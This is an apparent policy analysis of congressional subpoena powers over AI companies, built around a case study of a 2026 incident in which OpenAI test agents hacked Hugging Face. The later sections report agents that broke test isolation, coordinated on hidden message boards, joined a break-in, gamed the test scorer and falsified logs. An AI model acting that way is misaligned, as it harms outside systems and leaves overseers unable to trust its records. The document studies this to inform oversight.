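A company usually can't ask a judge to cancel a congressional subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. But if Congress subpoenas someone else who holds the company's records, the company can sue the holder to block it from handing them over. Many AI companies rent computers from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A committee that distrusted Larkfield could ask Larkfield's cloud provider for the network logs, and the provider might have less reason to resist.

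### Three ways to enforce one

If a company refuses, Congress can ask for a prosecution, sue, or arrest somebody.

Congress can seek prosecution under an 1857 law that makes defying a congressional subpoena a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The House or Senate votes to refer the case to a federal prosecutor. Under the law, the prosecutor has a duty to take it to a grand jury, but the Justice Department insists that it can decline. Even a conviction doesn't give Congress the evidence. Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack, but the committee had closed the year before without his testimony.

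In a civil suit, Congress asks a judge to order the company to comply. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court and can end the penalties by handing over the documents, so this route is much better at producing evidence, but it is slow. A 1978 statute lets the Senate bring such suits, but the House has no equivalent. When the House sued Trump's former White House counsel, Donald McGahn, a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that it had standing, meaning enough of a stake to sue. A smaller panel of the court then threw the case out because no law authorized the House to bring it. The two sides settled in 2021, and the court withdrew the panel's ruling. A House committee suing an AI company might therefore spend the first months arguing over whether it could sue.

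Congress can also order its own officers to arrest a witness and hold him until he complies or the Congress ends. This power, called inherent contempt, requires no prosecutor. Neither chamber seems to have used it since the 1930s, although Senator Ervin threatened to during Watergate and Nixon's aides then testified. If a committee had a chief executive arrested for withholding log files, public debate would probably focus on the arrest rather than the logs.

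### Trade secrets and lawyers' files

A company can't refuse a subpoena just because the information is a trade secret. In practice, the company and the committee negotiate. Staff may agree to read sensitive files in a locked room, or to warn the company before publishing anything. The company still takes a risk, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress. Larkfield, for example, couldn't sue a senator who read its source code aloud at a hearing.

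Attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations between lawyers and clients confidential, is less settled. In *Mazars*, Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep this privilege. But committees often claim the power to override it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The January 6 committee subpoenaed the lawyer John Eastman's emails from the university where he had worked, and Eastman sued, claiming privilege. According to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, the committee asked the judge to rule on the claim but reserved the argument that it could decide the claim itself. The judge ruled for the committee on another ground, that privilege doesn't protect communications that further a crime.

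After an incident, an AI company may put its lawyers in charge of the internal investigation and then claim that the best technical account of what happened is privileged. But privilege covers what the engineers told the lawyers, not the facts, so the logs and settings are still available. A committee with good engineers could reconstruct the incident from these records. Without that expertise, it might spend a year fighting for the company's report.

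Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but their employees do. A committee can still get an employee's testimony by asking a court to order it and bar prosecutors from using it against the employee. Prosecutors tend to dislike these orders because they can make a later prosecution much harder.

### How long it took to get Backpage's emails

The Senate's investigation of Backpage shows what happens when a technology company resists at every step. Backpage ran classified advertising websites, and sex traffickers used its "adult" sections to sell children. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill, wanted to know how the company screened ads in those sections. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Resolution Directing the Senate Legal Counsel to Bring a Civil Action* (2016)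 gives most of the dates in the dispute up to the committee's vote to sue.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2015 | The subcommittee asks Backpage for an interview |
| July 7, 2015 | It issues its first subpoena |
| August 6, 2015 | Backpage refuses, citing the First Amendment |
| October 1, 2015 | The subcommittee issues a narrower subpoena to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer |
| November 19, 2015 | Ferrer misses a hearing because he is abroad |
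| February 10, 2016 | The full committee votes 15–0 for a civil suit |
| March 17, 2016 | The Senate approves the suit 96–0 |
| August 5, 2016 | A federal judge orders Ferrer to comply |
| September 13, 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to delay the order |
| January 10, 2017 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on its report |

In November 2015 Backpage sent 16,838 pages, about 96 percent of them copies of what it had already given the police, and offered five million more pages of the same kind. It sent no more than twenty pages about how it reviewed and edited ads that weren't already public, and no internal emails on the subject. It also failed to list the documents it was withholding as privileged, and its lawyers couldn't say whose email accounts the company had searched.

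The subcommittee knew material was missing because it had spoken to more than fifty parties, some of whom had supplied emails from Backpage. It dropped five of its eight requests and sued over the three about reviewing ads and user accounts. It also considered a criminal referral but judged a civil suit faster and more likely to produce the documents.

The subcommittee eventually obtained hundreds of thousands of pages through the court order. It found that Backpage had used software to delete words such as "teenage" from ads before publishing them, which hid evidence that the person for sale was a child. The staff could establish what the software did largely from emails in which managers discussed it. Ferrer and other Backpage witnesses invoked the Fifth Amendment at the January 2017 hearing, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Senate Subcommittee Continues Investigation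 into Online Sex Trafficking*. The senators later asked the Justice Department to investigate the company, according to an announcement republished by Vote Smart. In March 2018 Congress passed a law making it easier to sue websites over sex trafficking, and the next month federal agents seized the site and Ferrer pleaded guilty.

Almost 21 months passed between the first request and the hearing on the report. Anthropic released Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in slightly less time, from March 2024 to November 2025. A committee that took as long to investigate an AI model would be reporting on one that few people still used. Its findings could still be useful, because a company may well test its models the same way for years, but they would come too late to affect the release of that model or the next few.

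Political will mattered in the Backpage case. Both parties supported the subpoena, and no senator voted against the suit. An AI company with strong support in one party could expect a closer vote. The staff also needed to know enough to recognize when documents didn't answer the subpoena. Any lawyer could see that thousands of pages of police correspondence didn't answer a question about editing ads, but a lawyer might not notice if Larkfield sent a million lines of logs from the wrong server.

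### What is different about AI records

Logs from AI agents can be enormous. Suppose Larkfield ran 500 copies of its agent, and each issued 2,000 commands. At ten seconds per command, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read all one million, or well over a year of full-time work. Software can search the logs much faster, but somebody has to decide what to search for.

A sample of a company's records often can't replace the full set. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million of its tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. That is enough to estimate how often the chatbot reproduces news articles, but sampling would be a poor way to find the one command that let an agent out of its test network.

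The company may not have kept the records. Destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, but the government has to prove an improper purpose, so routine deletion before anyone has asked for the records usually isn't obstruction. In the Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. A committee has no equally quick way to stop deletion. It can send a letter asking the company to preserve its records and hope that the company's lawyers take the obstruction law seriously.

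Even complete logs may not show what a model could do. Investigators would have to run the version the company was using to find out. That version may never have been public and may need expensive computers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it releases and those it uses heavily internally, but that doesn't necessarily cover every experimental version.

Some of this evidence would be dangerous if it leaked or were stolen. A transcript of an agent breaking into a server may show other people how to do it, and foreign spies would want a copy of an unreleased model. Companies can reasonably doubt that Congress would keep this evidence secure. In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, confirmed that hackers had broken into its network.

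Larkfield will therefore want to redact, and some redactions are harmless. The Backpage subpoena instructed Backpage to remove users' personal details. But if Larkfield blacks out the names of its servers, the committee's engineer can't tell which server's log goes with a staff message about an open route. Larkfield could instead give each server its own label, such as "Server A," and use it throughout. An expert could compare a few pages with the originals to check that the labels were accurate.

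### Copies, visits and tests

A committee can ask for copies of a company's records, send experts to look at them on the company's machines, or have a third party test the model.

| Form of access | Can a subpoena compel it? | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of records | Yes, if the records exist | Messages, settings, and the logs of one night | The company leaves something out, or Congress leaks it |
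| Supervised access at the company | No, the company has to agree | Huge logs and secret code | The company controls the machines and can see what the experts search for |
| Tests by a trusted third party | No, only the results of earlier tests | What a model is able to do | The company supplies a different version or limits the tests |

Supervised access has already gone wrong in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines the company controlled, and in November 2024 its engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work. The company recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts had to redo a good deal. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. A committee should insist that its experts can save their notes and results somewhere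 the company can't reach.

Third-party tests have a better precedent. In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Anthropic had agreed to the testing, but a company under investigation may be less willing.

Copies are the best choice for most of the evidence a committee would need, because a subpoena can compel them and the company can't take them back. In the Larkfield case, the committee could demand the settings file, the logs for that night and the staff messages, and visit only to check that the copies were complete. Even if Larkfield blamed an unknown flaw in the download server, an engineer might be able to test that claim on a rebuilt copy of the server, without the model.

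### What changes on January 3, 2027

When the new Congress meets on January 3, Democrats will hold the chairs and the subpoenas in both chambers.

The AI inquiry members have discussed most concerns Nvidia's compliance with limits on selling chips to China. Hendrix and Jackson report that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. They also list several Republicans who want answers, including the chairs of the House Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China committees.

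Representative Gregory Meeks, who is due to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, said on December 6 that he would continue the inquiry. House members had privately interviewed Jensen Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer that week. Meeks said the lawyer seemed to contradict much of what Huang had said the day before. He also said Huang had agreed to make Nvidia's employees and records available, according to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026). If Huang does so, the committee may not need a subpoena.

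Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Democrats are also asking whether any outside company influenced the Justice Department's position in OpenAI's copyright dispute. Like the Nvidia inquiry, this one is mostly about what people said and decided, so neither would show whether Congress can establish what an AI model did.

### Competing investigations and the Justice Department

Investigations of AI companies will have to compete for Congress's attention. In NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), Democratic staff describe plans to investigate the president's business interests and the government's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein case, among other subjects. ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) reports that House committees expect to begin several such inquiries at once. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and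 investigative efforts* (2026) also lists attempts to impeach Cabinet members, and the Senate would have to hold any trials.

Many of these inquiries need the same lawyers. The House Oversight Committee has unlimited jurisdiction, so it would be a natural place for an AI inquiry, but Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead it, has made the Epstein case and corruption his priorities. A select committee with its own staff would help, provided it didn't lose its best people to an impeachment.

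The Justice Department could make it even harder for Congress to obtain evidence. If an AI company defied a subpoena, the department, under Attorney General Todd Blanche, would decide whether to prosecute. It would also decide whether to act if the company's executives lied to Congress or its engineers deleted logs. Blanche, whom Garcia has said he wants to subpoena, has already said that the department has "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, according to an ABC News headline. He may be right, but a company on good terms with the White House would have little reason to fear a contempt prosecution.

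Congress could reduce this dependence with a law to speed up subpoena lawsuits or an independent office to prosecute contempt. Garvey (2019), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, discusses both for subpoenas to federal officials, but Congress could extend either to companies. Both would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so neither is likely to help before 2029.

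Until then, a Senate civil suit is probably the best way to get records from an unwilling AI company, because it doesn't depend on the Justice Department. The subcommittee held its hearing on the Backpage report about 18 months after issuing its first subpoena. At that pace, a Senate committee that wanted to report before the new Congress ends in January 2029 would have to issue its first subpoena by early July 2027.

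## What Congress found out about the Hugging Face breach of 2026

Between late July and early December 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least seven letters about the Hugging Face breach, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it. No committee is publicly known to have issued a subpoena. Some of the members' questions were very good, but nearly all the public answers came from the two companies, outside researchers, journalists and OpenAI employees.

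In early July, OpenAI tested thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as set, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

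### From the first disclosures to the October letter

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice. On July 28 OpenAI added that its agents had also got into accounts on other services.

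Senator Maria Cantwell raised the breach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, with an outside policy expert as the witness. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, then asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter is dated July 31 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), although press reports dated the request August 3. The letter includes no list of questions or records. Neither the committee nor OpenAI seems to have announced whether the briefing took place.

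Twenty-nine House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to OpenAI on August 10 with the 23 questions mentioned earlier. They gave the company two weeks to answer and asked it to publish its logs. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings immediately. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that most of what the members then knew about the breach came from the companies' disclosures. Some of their questions, however, drew on press reports.

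OpenAI published much more on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company's 37-page report and a 91-page one from outside evaluators, released the same day. Platformer noted that no law required OpenAI to disclose this much. The company answered Casar on August 31, a week late, and referred him mostly to material that it or others had already published. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient," listed nine matters the company had left open, and set a new deadline of September 15. He told Anthropic much the same about its reply to a similar letter, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

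Pressure from Congress had come mostly from Democrats until September 9, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for internal communications and technical records, and set a deadline of October 1. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

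Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI seven questions of his own the same day. The next day, Senator Van Hollen called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again, this time mainly about three researchers it had fired, and asked for answers by November 13. No reply to that letter has become public, and neither have any answers to Hawley or Blumenthal. OpenAI may have given some answers privately, so Congress could know more than it has made public.

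### How good the questions were

A technically competent committee has four tasks. The first is knowing which records to ask for, and members did better at this than Congress's reputation suggests.

In his letter, Blumenthal asked whether the outside evaluators had received "unrestricted access to the orchestration and prompt logs" for the whole operation (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Orchestration logs record which agents a company started, when, and with what settings, and prompt logs record the agents' instructions. A precise answer would have listed the logs that existed for each week and the ones the evaluators saw, so that anyone could tell which parts of OpenAI's account an outsider had been able to check.

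Casar's group asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internal model or agent had taken "an action outside its authorized boundary," and in what kind of work. The answer would help to show whether the breach was a one-off or the worst of many incidents. OpenAI would also need to say how many runs it had searched, because five incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than five in a million. Anthropic had already reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet. OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but Casar complained that the reply neither described nor counted them.

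The letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), ends with the question "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?" With an honest list, a committee would have known where to send its engineers first, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to sound certain about the same points later.

The members also asked for the exact instructions and scoring rules that OpenAI gave the agents. The published reports describe these without reproducing them. An engineer with the full text could judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits, and whether the scoring gave them a reason to cheat anyway.

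Other questions were weaker because they assumed there had been only one agent. Casar's group asked when "the agent" began the test, when it reached the internet and when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI could have answered truthfully about a single agent in July and left out that others had reached the internet in May. The early disclosures encouraged this mistake, but OpenAI had described the agents' shared message board at a security conference several days before the letter went out. A technical aide following the conference could have rewritten the questions in an hour.

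The members also asked OpenAI to release its logs to the public. The company had a good reason to refuse, because the logs would probably have contained working attack methods and some of Hugging Face's private information. A request to let two engineers inspect them in private would have been harder to refuse. Neither the Homeland Security letter nor Casar's told OpenAI to stop deleting records, which a first letter should do, but fifteen Republican state attorneys general did.

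### Reading the answers

Congress isn't known to have received any logs, so it has had little chance to show whether it can read them. It did have the two long reports of August 26, and members made some mistakes with them.

Blumenthal, citing the outside evaluators, wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. That appears to be a misreading. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents that took such risks gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn how the test worked.

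Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection," which makes it sound as if they were hiding from OpenAI's staff. But in the cases the evaluators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automatic scorer. Hiding from the people in charge would be even more worrying than cheating a scorer, and Congress might want different laws for the two.

Both mistakes are small and don't affect the members' main complaints. They are easy to make when an aide has a few days to read more than 120 pages, and a technical reviewer would probably have caught them. If errors like these appeared in a committee's final report, a company's lawyers could use them to attack the report.

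Testing OpenAI's explanations would have taken more work. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A committee would want to know how often the system raises false alarms on ordinary work, since a system that raises alarms constantly would also have flagged the breach early. It would also want to know whether the engineers had adjusted the system after studying this attack. No committee has published findings on that claim or on any other part of the breach.

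### What the outside evaluators could see

Three researchers learned more about the attack than anyone else outside the two companies. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI agreed to their investigation on July 29, eight days after admitting its part in the breach. They took no payment. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

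OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. No member of Congress is known to have seen anything comparable.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The researchers and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack.

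They couldn't run that model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either, and they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. The agreement also excluded the agents' message boards from May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13, the quality of the company's safeguards, and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. These are among the things Congress would most need to understand before writing a law.

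Within those limits, the three worked carefully. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Because that search favored agents that took part in the attack, the set couldn't show how many agents on the message board stayed out of it. On the last visit they received a broader set, covering agents that had used the main board during the week of the attack. To check how complete it was, they took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the traffic, though many transcripts had small pieces missing.

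A committee should run this kind of test on any large set of records a company hands over, though the test can only find gaps in the transcripts of agents that used this particular board. About a week after the report came out, the public learned that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks, and OpenAI may have known about it by June. This suggests that a choice of dates can leave out a lot, though it doesn't contradict what Wijk and colleagues found about one week in July.

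The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of them. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. Even with a complete set of transcripts, a committee would still need a second source, such as Hugging Face's own logs, before reporting that an agent had run a particular command.

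Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers' agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted the attackers' reasoning without questioning it. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A committee could use a different company's model, but it would have to pay for the computing and find people able to check the results.

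### The hearing of September 30

Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Nobody who had run the tests appeared in his place. Chris Painter, METR's president, explained the breach to the senators, mostly using figures his colleagues had published five weeks earlier.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter put the number of agents in the test at about 10,000. His colleagues had written "tens of thousands." They may have been counting different things, and a committee engineer with both documents would have asked about the difference. The total affects estimates of how common the behavior was. If 1,200 agents joined the message board, that is 12 percent of 10,000 but 3 percent of 40,000.

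The other witnesses knew about related subjects. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. He described models that knowingly do so while pursuing other goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, talked about AI systems that build their successors. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained how existing law might apply. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Mexico.

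Senators spent much of their time on policy, which is a proper subject for a Senate hearing. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, and several senators argued about whether stricter rules would help China. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public disclosure of what the most advanced models can do and of incidents involving them. The coverage mentions no new facts about what happened inside OpenAI, which is unsurprising because Hawley had given the company until the day after the hearing to produce its documents.

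Holding the hearing before collecting the records had some value because it put METR's findings before senators of both parties while people were paying attention. Hawley could also hold a second hearing once he has the documents, though he will no longer be chairman after January 3.

### Who established the main facts

| Fact | Who established it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, probably an AI agent, broke into Hugging Face | Company: Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI confirmed it on July 21 |
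| The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test | Company: OpenAI, July 21 | Outside evaluators read the transcripts |
| OpenAI took about a week to notice | Press: Reuters, in late July | OpenAI's later timeline broadly agrees |
| About 1,200 agents shared a message board and 700 joined the attack | Outside evaluators, August 26 | Records that OpenAI supplied |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Outside evaluators, August 26 | The agents' written reasoning, read largely by AI |
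| OpenAI staff saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May | Company: OpenAI, August 26 | OpenAI's word, since the evaluators could not examine May |
| Agents left nearly 20,000 posts on a German website | Outside researchers, by early September | The posts themselves |
| Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before | Employees, through the New York Times | OpenAI's reply to Casar does not mention the warnings |

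Congress did not establish any of the eight. Its letters may have encouraged OpenAI to publish more in August, but so may the state attorneys general, the press and the company's own wish to look responsible. Congress's clearest contribution is Casar's list of questions OpenAI wouldn't answer, which could be used to draft a subpoena.

That does not show that Congress lacks the skill to investigate an AI company. Casar's group was in the minority and could not compel an answer, and the Republicans who could have mostly didn't try. Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose chair is one of the few in the Senate who can issue a subpoena alone. In the Backpage case, the Senate subcommittee issued its first subpoena less than three months after its first request. By early December, more than four months had passed since Ogles and Ramirez asked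 OpenAI for a briefing. California's attorney general did subpoena OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

### Employees as sources

Several of the members' best questions started with something an insider had told a journalist. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of all its containment failures because Time magazine had quoted a staff member saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Casar asked about disconnected monitoring systems because Reuters had reported on them. Insiders know which records exist, so Congress depends heavily on them when only the company holds the logs.

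This is why the members took an interest in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI fired in October. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt, one of the three outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for raising safety concerns. They say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company. In his letter, Casar calls them "apparent whistleblowers" but also asks OpenAI what they had shared and with whom, so the members evidently didn't know.

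It is unclear whether the chats were related to the breach, and because the messages were set to disappear, the texts alone may never settle the dispute. A committee can still question all three and the managers who fired them. A friendly subpoena would give the researchers legal cover to talk.

Whichever account is right, other employees are likely to be more careful about whom they speak to. Congress could lose public sources as well as secret ones. When Blumenthal wrote in September that OpenAI's newest model was harder to monitor, he cited a post from Korbak's X account. Casar's group asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, but a committee would do better to give employees a lawyer's phone number and a clear explanation of how the law protects people who talk to Congress.

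### Three ways to read the episode

People who want a select committee can argue that the hardest technical work is already done. OpenAI and the evaluators have explained much of what the agents did in July, just as crash investigators had explained the Boeing software before House staff began reading the company's emails. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the useful questions now are why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, who authorized it, and whether anyone passed the warning from late May to their superiors. A chief counsel could answer these with staff messages and a dozen depositions.

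A single committee would also be more efficient. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to the same chief executive on the same day, made overlapping complaints about the evaluators' access, and set deadlines a week apart. But the Senate already had a committee with the power to compel the records, and that committee is not known to have used that power. A new committee led by equally cautious people would have written the same letters.

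Those who want Congress to hire permanent technical staff first would point to the errors in the letters and the question about "the agent." By September, somebody needed to compare OpenAI's report with the evaluators' report and with accounts from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. OpenAI and the evaluators used different labels, IM1 and HPIM, for what was evidently the same model. A team at GAO could have produced a reliable comparison in a couple of weeks for every office to use. The comparison would have improved the questions, but it would not have gotten them answered, since GAO has no general right to a private company's logs. Somebody in Congress also wrote most of the questions well without such a team.

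The case for having outsiders investigate instead of Congress looks strongest here. Three researchers made more progress in six days than the House and Senate did in four months, and the senators learned about the attack from the president of METR. But OpenAI chose what the researchers saw and which dates it covered, and could have ended their work at any time. METR seems to agree that this isn't enough, and now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

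Only a law could guarantee such access if a company didn't want to grant it. Congress would also need people who notice what an investigation has left out. Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal all objected within two weeks that the evaluators had seen too little. They could see without an engineer's help that a report about one week in July couldn't explain what had happened since May.
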